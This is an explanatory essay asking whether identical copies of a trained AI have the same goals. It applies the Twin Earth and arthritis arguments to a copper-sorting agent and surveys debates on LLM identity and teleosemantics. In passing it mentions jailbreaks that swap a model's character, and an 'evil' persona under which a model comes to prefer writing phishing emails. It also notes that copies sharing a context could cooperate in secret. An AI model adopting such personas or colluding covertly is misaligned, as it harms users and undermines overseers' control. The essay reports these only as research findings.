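# Do identical copies of a trained AI have the same goals in different environments?

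## The Twin Earth argument and the question it raises about copied AI systems

An AI system of the kind widely used today is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input (a camera image, a sentence, a sensor reading) into an output (a reply, a movement of an arm). During training, a computer runs the system through many examples or attempts at a task and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the outputs come closer to what the developers want. The weights usually stay fixed after that, and the developers deploy the system, or put it to use. Because weights are only numbers, anyone who has them can load them onto many machines. Each running system with the same weights is a copy. The training environment is the real or simulated surroundings in which the system was trained, and a copy's deployment environment is the surroundings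 in which it runs. Two copies can have very different deployment environments.

Externalism, a position in the philosophy of mind and language, gives a reason to doubt that copies of a trained AI share their goals, even though they share everything that training gave them. Externalists hold that what a thought or a word is about depends partly on facts outside the thinker. If that is also true of an AI system's goals, two copies with the same weights, and even the same internal state at the same moment, could have different goals because their surroundings differ. The best-known argument for externalism is Twin Earth, a science fiction thought experiment from the 1970s about two planets. It concerns human speakers, and applying it to AI copies is less straightforward than it looks.

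### Two speakers and two liquids

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument first in *Meaning and reference* (1973) and then at length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). He argued against a pair of assumptions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* sets out. The first is that to grasp a word's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines its extension, which is the set of things the word is true of. The extension of "rabbit", for example, is the set of rabbits. Together the assumptions imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

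Putnam meant what he called narrow psychological states, which a person can be in regardless of what else exists. He called states like ordinary jealousy wide, because one person can be jealous of another only if the other exists.

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H2O but a compound with a very long formula, which he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst, and the English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". The story is set in 1750, when neither planet had the chemistry to find the difference. Oscar lives on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth, and the two are duplicates in appearance, feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" is true of H2O, while Twin Oscar's is true of XYZ, the only such liquid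 that he or anyone around him has ever met. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". The two men are in the same psychological state but their words have different extensions, so the state does not by itself fix what the word applies to.

Putnam explains the meaning of words like "water" by how people introduce them. A speaker who points at a glass and says "this is water" uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, presuming that the glass holds what the community has mostly called "water" before. If it turns out to hold gin, the speaker withdraws the example. Finding out what makes two samples the same liquid requires investigation, which may take a long time. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, although nobody at the time could have shown it. This is Putnam's answer to the objection that the word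 covered any clear, drinkable liquid in 1750 and that chemists narrowed it later.

A second version of the story is closer to the case of copied machines. Putnam imagined that only experts can tell aluminium pots from molybdenum pots, that Twin Earth has molybdenum where Earth has aluminium, and that the two names are switched there. The two Oscars, who know no metallurgy and so cannot tell the metals apart, may again be in the same state when they say "aluminium", but the Oscar on Earth is referring to aluminium and the one on Twin Earth to molybdenum. This version also avoids a technical flaw in the water story. Human bodies are largely water, so a person on a planet without H2O could not be an exact duplicate of anyone on Earth.

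### From words to wants

Putnam's conclusion was about words rather than goals, and he allowed that the two Oscars had the same thoughts. Another American philosopher, Burge (1982), argued in *Other Bodies* that this concession was wrong. In his example, Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. Adam's counterpart on Twin Earth runs through the same words in his head, but he hopes for XYZ, which Burge calls "twater". Burge gave two reasons. First, it is hard to see how the counterpart could have acquired the concept of water, since he has never come across any or met anyone who has, and no word on his planet translates ours. Second, if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs ("that is water") would be false while Adam's were true, although the two men formed their beliefs in parallel and equally successful ways. The same reasoning applies to hopes, because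 if the counterpart hoped for water, finding a lake full of XYZ would not fulfil his hope.

Burge claimed that Adam and his counterpart differ in the content of their thoughts, meaning the way each of them thinks of the world, and not just in the objects to which each applies it. He distinguished this from a less interesting difference. Suppose Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If someone swaps the apple for one that looks the same but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief is now about a different apple and is false, but what he believes of it has not changed. Two copies of an AI system routinely differ in this less interesting way when they reach for different objects.

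Putnam had blurred the distinction by describing "water" as partly indexical, like "here" or "I", whose reference shifts with the speaker's situation. *Other Bodies* tests this description by imagining an English speaker who lands on Twin Earth. The traveller would be mistaken to call the lake "water" but not to call the place "here", so the reference of "water" does not shift as that of "here" does.

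The outside facts can also be about how a community uses a word. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, described a patient who has many ordinary beliefs about his arthritis and one odd one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, sensations and words, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments. He concluded that this second man lacks some, and probably all, of the first man's beliefs about arthritis, because "arthritis" in his community does not mean arthritis and he knows no other word that does. Critics such as Tim Crane reply that the man has the same notion in both communities, a slightly eccentric one of his own, and point out that his dispositions to behave are the same in each. Burge granted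 that someone with an incomplete grasp of a notion also has some other content that roughly fits his understanding, so both descriptions may be correct.

The terms "narrow content" and "wide content" come from this debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, the narrow content of a mental state depends only on the individual's intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings, so any exact duplicate must share it. Wide content depends partly on the environment or, many externalists would add, on the individual's history. Some externalists think almost all content is wide. Others think most beliefs and desires have both kinds, but disagree about what the narrow content would be. Some philosophers, including Crane, deny that the Twin Earth and arthritis thought experiments show that any content is wide.

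### Copper at one plant, an alloy at the other

Suppose developers train an agent to fill a bin with copper pipe fittings. Its only sensors are a camera and a probe that measures electrical conductivity, and in training every fitting with the right colour and conductivity was copper. The developers then install one copy at Plant A, which stocks copper fittings, and another at Plant B, which stocks fittings made of an alloy that gives the same readings on both sensors. No metallurgist would class the alloy as copper, so it is not a borderline case. Each copy picks fittings off the belt, drops them in its bin and stops when the bin is full. Do the two copies have the same goal?

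"Want" implies no feeling here. It is enough that some state inside the agent steers what it does, and that some outcome would count as success. Even so, at least three answers are open:

- Both copies want copper. The copy at Plant A has succeeded, and the copy at Plant B has filled its bin with the wrong metal.
- The copy at Plant A wants copper and the copy at Plant B wants the alloy, as Twin Oscar wants XYZ. Both have succeeded, at different things.
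- Neither goal was ever about a metal. Both copies want whatever produces those two readings, and both have got it.

Putnam's verdict on the Oscars does not pick out the second answer as quickly as one might expect. Twin Oscar learned the word "water" among lakes of XYZ. The copy at Plant B has no such past: its weights come from training on copper, and it met the alloy afterwards. It is more like the English speaker who has just landed on Twin Earth, and who, on Burge's view, still means water and is wrong about the lake. Applied to the agent, this favours the first answer. A true counterpart of Twin Oscar would be an agent that other developers had trained on the alloy from the start and that happened to end up with the same weights, number for number. Externalist reasoning does give that agent a different goal from the one at Plant A. So the judgement depends heavily on whether a copy's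 training or its present surroundings fix what its goal is about, and externalists disagree among themselves on that. (A robot trained entirely in a simulator is a stranger case still, close to the philosopher's brain in a vat, since it met no metal at all in training.)

Another difference between the Oscars and the agent is that people intend "water" to name a single kind of liquid, and they defer to chemists about which kind that is. Nothing in the agent's camera, probe and weights obviously corresponds to such an intention. This makes the third answer appealing, and an externalist who rejects it has to explain what else ties the agent's goal to copper.

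### What "same goal" can mean

People who disagree about the two plants may mean different things by "the same goal". One may mean that the two copies' goals have the same satisfaction condition, the state of the world that would count as achieving the goal. Another may mean that the copies have the same internal goal state, the pattern of numbers or activity that functions as the goal in a copy's computation. A third may mean only that the copies have the same dispositions to act, so that they would respond in the same way to any input they could receive.

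Suppose the two copies are strict duplicates, with the same weights, inputs, memory and momentary internal states. It follows that they have the same internal goal states and the same dispositions. The remaining dispute is whether their goals have the same satisfaction condition, meaning what would have to happen for the goal to be met. Logs of sensor readings and arm movements cannot settle this, because the logs from Plant A and Plant B would be identical.

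The copies at Plant A and Plant B have the same dispositions if they are compared in the same environment. If they were exchanged, each would do exactly what the other did. Their dispositions can seem to differ if one describes the first copy as disposed to put copper in bins and the second as disposed to put alloy in bins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an astronaut on the Moon who can lift a weight that a person on Earth cannot. That does not make the astronaut stronger, because a fair comparison puts both in the same place. Defenders of narrow content rely on this way of comparing causal powers, though Burge has objected that scientists often identify a thing's powers relative to its normal environment.

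Outside the artificial case of strict duplicates, internal state and dispositions can also vary independently. Two copies with the same goal state may act differently because they have different memories, and two systems with quite different internals may behave alike.

Which sense of "goal" matters depends on the question. A maintenance engineer can predict where the arm will go from its dispositions alone. For the customer who ordered copper, the bin at Plant B is wrong on any theory. But whether the copy is making an error about its own goal or competently pursuing a different one depends on the goal's satisfaction condition. The remedies could differ too, since a better probe might help a copy that is seeking copper but would do much less for one that is seeking the alloy.

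### Doubts about the thought experiment

All this assumes that Putnam was right to say that XYZ is not water. The philosopher Haukioja points out that this verdict relies on a further premise, that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. That premise is a claim about essences, the hidden natures that make things the kinds they are. It doesn't follow from a theory of how words refer or from the discovery that water is H2O.

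McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that Putnam was in no position to rely on the Twin Earth example. Philosophers often treat Putnam's views on words like "water" as the same as Saul Kripke's. Kripke held that water has its chemical nature in every possible world, regardless of anyone's interests. Putnam came to reject that, and held that which properties are important depends on what people are trying to explain. On his view, composition matters because it explains how substances behave. But if a liquid such as XYZ shared all of water's observable properties and had a different structure, modern chemistry would be badly wrong somewhere, and the reason for caring about composition would also be in doubt. McDowell does not conclude that XYZ is water. He thinks that what people should say would depend on whatever theory replaced the present one.

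This objection is serious for the water story but largely doesn't apply to the copper case. The alloy only has to match copper on two instruments of limited precision, not in every observable respect, so an assay or perhaps a density measurement would tell the metals apart. Their difference in composition still explains differences in their behaviour, so the example is consistent with chemistry. It has the same form as Putnam's aluminium story, in which experts could always distinguish the two metals.

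The part about interests is harder to set aside. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) said he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water", with or without a footnote about XYZ depending on why he was translating. Likewise, a chemist might sort the fittings at the two plants by composition and an electrician by conductivity. Human speakers at least belong to a community whose purposes can decide which classification to use. For the agent, it is unclear whether the relevant purposes are the developers', the plant's or the agent's own, if it has any. The essentialism objection therefore leaves the question about the copies open, but it means that "copper" is not the only kind their goal might pick out.

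*'Water' and 'Water'* (2025) raises a more recent objection: the argument works only if Oscar and Twin Oscar utter the same word, and no plausible theory of what makes two utterances the same word gives that result. The test cannot be sameness of meaning, because Putnam concludes that the meanings differ. It cannot be sameness of sound either, because a speaker with a cold would then be using a different word. The paper leaves open whether externalism is true. The objection is less pressing for copied systems, because the two sorting agents share an internal state that the same weights produce from the same inputs, and that state can be identified without a theory of words.

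The whole argument may also rest on an intuition that not everyone shares. Fodor wrote in 1987 that the Twin Earth problem is "just a handful of intuitions" with a commentary, in a passage quoted in *Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds*. Experiments partly support him. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe gave online participants a Twin Earth story and a choice of three replies. Among those who read about water and passed the comprehension checks, 25% said that the liquid was not water, 21% said that it was, and 54% said that it was water in one sense but ultimately not truly water in another. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), which describes three further experiments, also found that ordinary speakers consider both appearance and underlying nature.

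Koch and Wiegmann (2022), in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, found judgements much closer to Putnam's. They first taught participants to distinguish what is true from what a speaker has good reason to believe. In their story, a group of people from Earth arrive on Twin Earth in 1750, and one of them, Mary, points to a pond of XYZ and says that there is water in it. Participants were mainly asked whether her statement was true or false, with further questions about what "water" referred to and meant. About 85% judged the statement false. The two sets of findings are compatible if many people see two senses of "water" and, when they have to choose, go by composition. Putnam's verdict therefore remains defensible, but these findings don't show that it is the only reasonable one, and judgements about a familiar word are only indirect evidence about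 a machine's goals.

Mary is the traveller the copy at Plant B resembles. In the second half of the experiment, her story continued over forty years. In one version, the settlers drank, cooked with and talked about the liquid throughout; in the other, they slept. Mary then repeated her statement at the same pond. Among participants who read that the settlers had lived there normally, 32% changed their answer from false to true, compared with 2% of those who read that the settlers had slept. In a parallel experiment with salt, the figures were 47% and 9%. Even among people who agree with Putnam about the day of arrival, then, many think that long use in new surroundings can change what a word refers to.

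## Establishing what two copies have in common

In the example of the two plants, the copies were strict duplicates, but loading the same weights onto two machines is not enough to make them so. Two copies may seem to want different things for ordinary reasons, which anyone who suspects a Twin Earth effect has to rule out first.

### What can differ when the weights are the same

The weights alone do not determine what a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will do. An LLM processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer passes a list of numbers through the model's layers, and the weights determine how each layer changes the list. The intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on both the weights and the context. The context is all the text the model is working from at that point: the developer's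 standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages and the replies so far. If one copy has a system prompt about selling a company's insurance and another has a prompt about comparing insurers impartially, their activations will differ before either produces a word. The copies will also pursue different ends, which can be explained without externalism.

The computer keeps some activations for use with later tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that, at certain layers, it calculates two further lists for each token, a key that works like an index entry and a value that holds the information itself. It stores both in a cache and uses them when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles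 a plan. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", they found that a pattern representing "rabbit" was active before the line began and then steered the line towards that word. Another copy with the same weights but a different cache would not have had that aim.

Many agents also have a memory outside the model, such as a file of notes they can search, and tools such as a web browser or a database. If the copy at Plant A has a note that the customer rejected yesterday's batch, it may inspect fittings more strictly than the copy at Plant B, even though both have the same weights.

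Random sampling and rounding can also make copies differ. An LLM outputs probabilities for the next token, and the computer usually picks a token at random according to them. Even if both copies use the same random numbers, two machines may get slightly different results from the same calculation. Computers round most results, so the order of a sum can matter: in standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, but 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1. Chips that split a sum among many processors do not always add the parts in the same order. Beckmann and Butlin think the resulting differences are plausibly too small to alter the content of a pattern like the one for "rabbit". They can still change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and from then on the copies have different contexts.

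Because these things can vary separately, two people may disagree about whether two systems are "the same AI" without disagreeing about any fact. Suppose researchers train an LLM for debates in which two copies argue and a third judges. All three have the same weights. But training rewards the debaters for winning and the judge for picking the right side, and the prompt makes clear which part each copy has, so it is also reasonable to call the judge a different AI. At least seven senses of the phrase are in play:

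| Two systems have the same... | if... | The copies at the two plants |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining | both descend from one initial training run, even if developers adjusted them differently later | Yes |
| weights | every number that training fixed is equal | Yes |
| context | both work from a single record of inputs and outputs | No, though their records match |
| activations | the outputs of both depend on one and the same earlier computation | No, though their activations match |
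| memory | both can use a single store of notes | Only if someone connects them |
| reward | training scored their actions together | No, since the copies started running after training |
| role in training | training gave the same kind of incentive in the kind of situation both are in | Yes |

Strict duplicates have matching contexts and activations but don't share them, much as Oscar and Twin Oscar have matching memories of different childhoods. The difference between matching and sharing matters a good deal for whether two systems can cooperate in secret, because a signal in a shared context would reach both. It matters less for what their goals are about, and the rows on training are more relevant to that, since training formed whatever goals the copies have.

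### One network on two computers

Philosophers usually state externalism in terms of internal duplicates, individuals who are the same on the inside. For people, the skin is a rough but adequate boundary between inside and outside. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, doubt that the notion applies as easily to AI. They leave open whether two copies of one neural network are internal duplicates if one runs on a more powerful computer, and whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside it.

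Whether two copies are duplicates depends on the level of description. Two computers with different chips are not physical duplicates, but they may carry out the same computation step for step. If a goal depends on the computation, as many philosophers of mind would hold, the difference in chips is irrelevant. A difference in speed is harder to assess. If the copies sort fittings on a moving belt, the slower one may still be processing one image when the next fitting passes, and so will miss fittings that the faster one catches. The two copies would give the same output for every input and yet fill their bins at different rates. They are duplicates only if one ignores time, though it seems odd to conclude that they have different goals.

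Where one draws the line between an agent and its surroundings can change how one classifies a case. Suppose each copy looks up part numbers in a local database, and the same entry reads "copper" at Plant A and "alloy" at Plant B. If the database is part of the agent, the copies differ internally, and even someone who rejects externalism can accept that their goals differ. If it is part of the surroundings, the copies differ only in their environment, which an externalist might cite as a reason their goals differ. One workable convention is to count as internal whatever would go with the copy if its operators moved it to another site. That includes the weights, the cache and the copy's own notes, but not the plant's database. This convention doesn't resolve what belongs to a mind, but it keeps the boundary in the same place for both copies.

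### Which thing has the goal?

So far, "the copy" has meant the thing that has a goal. In current AI services, it is not obvious what that thing is. It might be the weights, the computer running them, the conversation, or the character the user seems to be talking to.

The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that what we talk to is something close to the conversation. He uses the term "quasi-desires" to avoid assuming that LLMs have minds. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he says that a system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire. He allows that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can meet this low standard.

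Chalmers reaches his answer by ruling out three candidates. He rejects the model, meaning the abstract function that the weights define, because it does not change during a conversation and its behaviour varies so widely between contexts that no coherent set of desires fits it. He rejects a particular piece of hardware because a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. One machine also handles many users at once, and Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that clusters of processors often interweave the computations for different chats. Chalmers also rejects the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, because some services switch models partway through and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. He settles on the thread,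 a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before. He compares this transfer to memory, and when bodily and psychological continuity do not coincide, he leans towards psychological continuity, for people as well as for AI.

Beckmann and Butlin object that the text of a conversation carries over less than it seems to. Only the model that computed a cache can use it, so when a service switches models, the new one has to reprocess the whole text and build its own. If the switch came just after Claude had written "His hunger", the new model might end the line with "habit", and the plan to reach "rabbit" would be lost even though the text still read smoothly. When the same model moves to another server, reprocessing the text recreates almost exactly the same activations, including the plan. They conclude that a switch of models probably results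 in a new mind, and prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Congdon says that an engineer could in principle alternate between two companies' models token by token, and he expects that the reply would still be coherent. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. He also points out that one instruction, such as to play a villain, can reverse the quasi-beliefs an LLM seems to have, which makes them look more like predictions for a context than lasting attitudes.

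The dispute between threads and virtual instances makes little difference for two copies with the same weights, because no one switches the model at either plant and, under both views, each copy has its own goal. Congdon's second point, that the same weights can support opposite aims, matters more because it means we can't infer a copy's goal from its weights alone.

This is one reason to look to the character instead. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters LLMs play can have beliefs and desires. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, on which, roughly, a system has a desire if attributing that desire allows efficient and accurate predictions that a description of the system's physical parts does not. Nobody could predict a chatbot's next reply by working through billions of multiplications,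 but a user who assumes the character wants to help often can.

Keeling and Street test this against two comparisons. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man talks to a volleyball he calls Wilson. Two people guessing Wilson's opinions would have nothing to check their guesses against, whereas two people guessing a chatbot's opinions could check theirs against its replies. In the second comparison, a Dungeons & Dragons player acts as a ruthless queen. Attributing desires to the queen helps predict what happens, but the player's own beliefs and wishes explain it at least as well, so there is no need to count the queen as a second mind. They think an LLM has no such player behind the character, because its behaviour outside its role as an assistant does not fit any coherent psychology.

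Keeling and Street think a character can continue when the hardware changes, and even when the model does, as long as the new model can keep playing the same character. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that such continuity is an illusion, comparing a chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time and only the notes carry over. Keeling and Street reply that a second doctor with exactly the first one's memories and dispositions would be a continuation of the first, and that two running copies of one model are alike in that way. But they think a sudden "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards, may replace one character with another.

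The argument depends on Dennett's account of desire. Chalmers speaks only of quasi-beliefs because, he notes, most philosophers do not think that being interpretable as a believer is enough for having beliefs. Keeling and Street claim only that their view is plausible if an account like Dennett's is right. They also concede that some characters are too thin to count as having desires. If a user types "You are a pirate", for example, the instruction and the model's training to predict text are enough to explain the pirate talk.

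However, there is independent evidence that characters correspond to something inside the model. Lu and colleagues, as summarised by Beckmann and Butlin, had three LLMs play 275 roles and found that a few dimensions of the models' activations accounted for most of the differences between roles. The main dimension was closeness to the default assistant. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern that tracks how much a model prefers a task. When the model acted as the assistant, the pattern was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it became strong for phishing when the model took on an "evil" persona.

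Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment using a long conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious. They altered the cached activations for the model's earlier replies, but not the weights or the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. These results are preliminary, but they are good evidence that two copies can differ in character even when their weights and transcripts are the same.

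Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways to build characters into an account of what has the goal. On the first, the goal belongs to a stretch of one conversation during which a single persona is active. But a new persona would start with access to everything in the old one's cache. By comparison, people usually say that Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, remained the same man. On the second, the goal belongs to the machinery in the model that produces the persona, so every conversation with the helpful assistant is with the same mind. But these conversations share no memories, and one user might convince the assistant of something while another convinces it of the opposite. The second view also requires sharp boundaries between personas, for which the evidence is still limited. Beckmann and Butlin keep both views as candidates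 alongside the virtual instance.

*The Pando Problem* adds that developers could probably move a character to a different model by fine-tuning that model on enough examples. Sharing weights would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for sharing a character. An AI's idea of what it is may also matter. *The Artificial Self* reports that telling an AI to identify with something such as its persona or its model family can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

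If the weights had the goal, the two plants would share one bearer with one goal, and the only question would be whether events at each plant satisfied it. If the machinery behind a persona had the goal, and the sorting agent had anything like a persona, the two plants would share one mind, and a Twin Earth verdict would mean that this mind wanted copper at one plant and the alloy at the other. Threads and virtual instances avoid that result because each plant has its own, but they raise a different problem. A thread begins when a copy starts running, so the thread at Plant B never took part in training and has never encountered copper. If training on copper gives it a goal about copper, it must inherit that goal through the weights, much as an animal inherits instincts that natural selection shaped in its ancestors.

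When comparing copies, it is most useful to assume that goals belong to the running copy. A running copy can have its own context, memory and surroundings, and it exists even without a conversation or a character. But anyone who assumes this should count the training of the weights as part of the copy's history, or explain why not.

### Four kinds of history

Oscar and Twin Oscar grew up apart, whereas copies of a trained AI normally have all their training in common. Whether the Twin Earth argument applies to them therefore depends on how the copies came to be where they are. Applying Putnam's story to trained systems gives four cases:

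- Case 1, one training and two deployments. Developers train an agent on copper and install copies at Plant A and Plant B.
- Case 2, two trainings with the same result. One team trains an agent on copper and another trains an agent on the alloy. Everything the two agents observe in training matches, and the weights come out the same.
- Case 3, a simulator and then a robot. Developers train a controller entirely in a simulator, then load its weights into a physical robot that handles real metal.
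- Case 4, a move during operation. A copy has been working with copper for some time. Its operators then switch it to the alloy, with its memory and current activations intact.

In case 4, what the copy deals with changes, whether or not its hardware does. An AI service can move a conversation from servers in New York to servers in Texas while the user and the topic stay the same, and this need not matter philosophically. A controller could also stay on one computer in a data centre while its operators disconnect it from the arm at Plant A and connect it to the arm at Plant B. The second example is an instance of case 4, even though no machine has moved.

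Only case 2 has both features that Putnam's argument needs: the two agents match internally, and each has a separate history with its own metal. The copies in case 1 share a single history up to deployment. Case 4 concerns one individual before and after a change, like Mary and the other settlers on Twin Earth. In case 3, the training doesn't determine what kind of metal, if any, the goal concerns.

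Case 2 is possible because of how training works. At each step, the computer calculates new weights from the old ones:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*w*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ stands for the weights at step *t*, *d*ₜ for the data at that step, including any reward, *r*ₜ for the random numbers the procedure uses, and *U* for the rule for adjusting the weights. The metal does not appear in the formula and can affect the weights only through the data. Suppose the two teams start with the same weights and use the same rule, random numbers and order of arithmetic. The two agents then act alike at the first step. As long as the two environments return the same readings and rewards, each adjustment leaves both agents with the same weights, so they act alike at the next step too. The environments only have to respond in the same way to the actions that the agents actually take during training, and can differ in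 other respects.

In a physical plant this would be very unlikely. Camera readings flicker slightly even when nothing moves, so even two training runs on the same metal would not match number for number. If each reading independently had a 99.9% chance of matching, the chance of 10,000 readings all matching would be about 1 in 22,000, and training often involves far more readings than that. If the two metals only looked alike on average, training would tend to produce agents that behave similarly but have different weights. A match is more likely with very crude sensors, such as a probe that detects only whether a fitting conducts. A match is easy to arrange in simulation, where two programs could be identical except for a label on the material that affects nothing else, but it is doubtful that such a label makes the simulated metals different in kind.

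The rewards have to match too. If the first team used a chemical assay and rewarded its agent only for copper, a second team using the same assay would never reward the alloy, and the two agents' weights would soon diverge. The second team must therefore reward its agent for picking up the alloy, either because it wants the alloy or because it mistakes it for copper. A team that wants the alloy is like the people of Twin Earth, who make no mistake when they call XYZ "water". A theory on which developers' intentions help determine an agent's goal could treat the case where the team wants the alloy differently from the case where it is mistaken.

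The requirement is stricter for an LLM, because the two worlds would have to supply the same training text, character for character. That text would also have to leave out modern chemistry, as Putnam did by setting his example in 1750. If one world's chemistry books gave the formula of water as H2O and the other's gave a different formula, the two models' weights would almost certainly differ, and so would their answers to a simple question about chemistry.

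The externalist argument does not require case 2 to happen. Burge's second arthritis patient was the first patient in an imagined alternative life, and an externalist can likewise ask what a real sorting agent's goal would have been if every fitting in its training had been made of the alloy. But anyone judging real copies will nearly always face cases 1, 3 and 4.

Some real systems will also share only part of their training, because developers often fine-tune one pretrained model separately for different customers. If one team fine-tuned such a model on copper, another fine-tuned it on the alloy, and the weights happened to come out the same, the two agents would differ only in the last part of their training. Whether that counts as a Twin Earth case depends on which part of the training gave each agent its goal.

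## Judging the copies by their training history

If training gave the sorting agent its goal, then something in the agent's past determines what one of its present states is about. Philosophers have developed this idea in two main ways. Teleosemantics holds that a state's content depends on what selection or learning shaped the state to do, while causal-chain theories hold that a word's reference depends on the history of its use. Few defenders of either had copied machines in mind, so judging the two plants usually means applying their theories to a new case. In case 1, where both plants run copies of one trained agent, the theories imply that the copies have the same goal. In case 2, where separate trainings on copper and on the alloy produce identical weights, they imply that the goals differ, but only if training can tie a goal to a metal and not just to the sensor readings it produces.

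### What a state is supposed to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. On the usual account, its function is to pump, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping having helped earlier animals survive, while the noise didn't help. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys teleosemantics, which explains meaning in similar terms. On this view, a belief can be false and a desire can go unfulfilled, and what counts as failure depends on what past selection favoured the belief or desire for.

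Ruth Millikan, one of the first philosophers to develop such a theory, applies hers to a frog that darts its tongue at small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds. This response helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so on Millikan's theory the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. When the frog snaps at a small dark thing that isn't food, the signal is false, even if the frog's eyes are working perfectly.

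That signal resembles a belief, since it is right or wrong depending on how things already are. A goal is supposed to change things, so an empty bin does not make the goal of filling it mistaken. Ward (2026) points out in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that philosophers have written much less about states that shape what a system does than about states that describe the world. David Papineau's theory is an exception because it starts with desires. He holds that the satisfaction condition of a desire is "that effect which it is the desire's biological purpose to produce". By this he means the effect that led some past process to favour that type of desire. The process may be natural selection or an individual's own learning. In the case of learning, the effect is whatever the individual found rewarding. Papineau then explains beliefs through desires. Roughly,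 each belief has a condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire behind the action, and the belief is true if that condition holds. For example, someone who wants food and walks to the fridge is acting on the belief that there is food in the fridge.

In the sorting agent, the belief-like state is the one that arises when the camera and probe detect a suitable fitting. The goal state is whatever keeps the arm working until the bin is full. They can go wrong separately. A smudged lens may cause a false belief, and a jammed arm leaves the goal unmet even if every belief is true.

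Critics object that selection could not have favoured some human desires, such as a wish to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could answer that such a desire recombines concepts that got their content from simpler beliefs and desires. The problem doesn't arise for the sorting agent, because it has only one task, but it does arise for an LLM agent that accepts any instruction in English.

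### How reward could give an agent a goal

This applies to AI only if training is enough like selection. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that it is, although the analogy is imperfect. In both natural selection and learning, features persist or change because of their effects, though natural selection acts on the traits in a population and learning acts on the dispositions or weights in a system. Such a process needs something with features that can change, an environment that provides its inputs and is affected by its outputs, and feedback that determines which features stay.

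Reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a number called a reward after each action, has all of these. Suppose the sorting agent learns by a common method, Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it corrects the estimate by some fraction of this error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

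Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation, and *γ* is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Gripping a fitting earns no reward, and dropping a fitting in the bin earns 1. If the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9 and the agent corrects half of each error, the first three attempts go like this:

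| Attempt | Estimate for gripping | Estimate for dropping in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

On the second attempt, for example, gripping brings no reward but leads to a situation with an estimate of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the agent adds half of that to its estimate for gripping. After many attempts, the estimates approach 0.9 for gripping and 1 for the situation that follows. The agent now reliably grips fittings because gripping makes it possible to fill the bin, although gripping itself has never been rewarded. We can explain why the agent has this disposition by citing what the disposition led to, just as we explain why animals have hearts.

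Butlin argues that this sensitivity to later consequences is what gives a whole system a goal, rather than giving its parts functions. His contrasting example is AlexNet, an image classifier that learned from the correct label for each picture. Its answers had no effect on which picture came next, so its training could not favour an answer for its later effects. By the same test, an LLM that has only learned to predict text has no goals, though the reinforcement learning that developers now commonly add could give it some.

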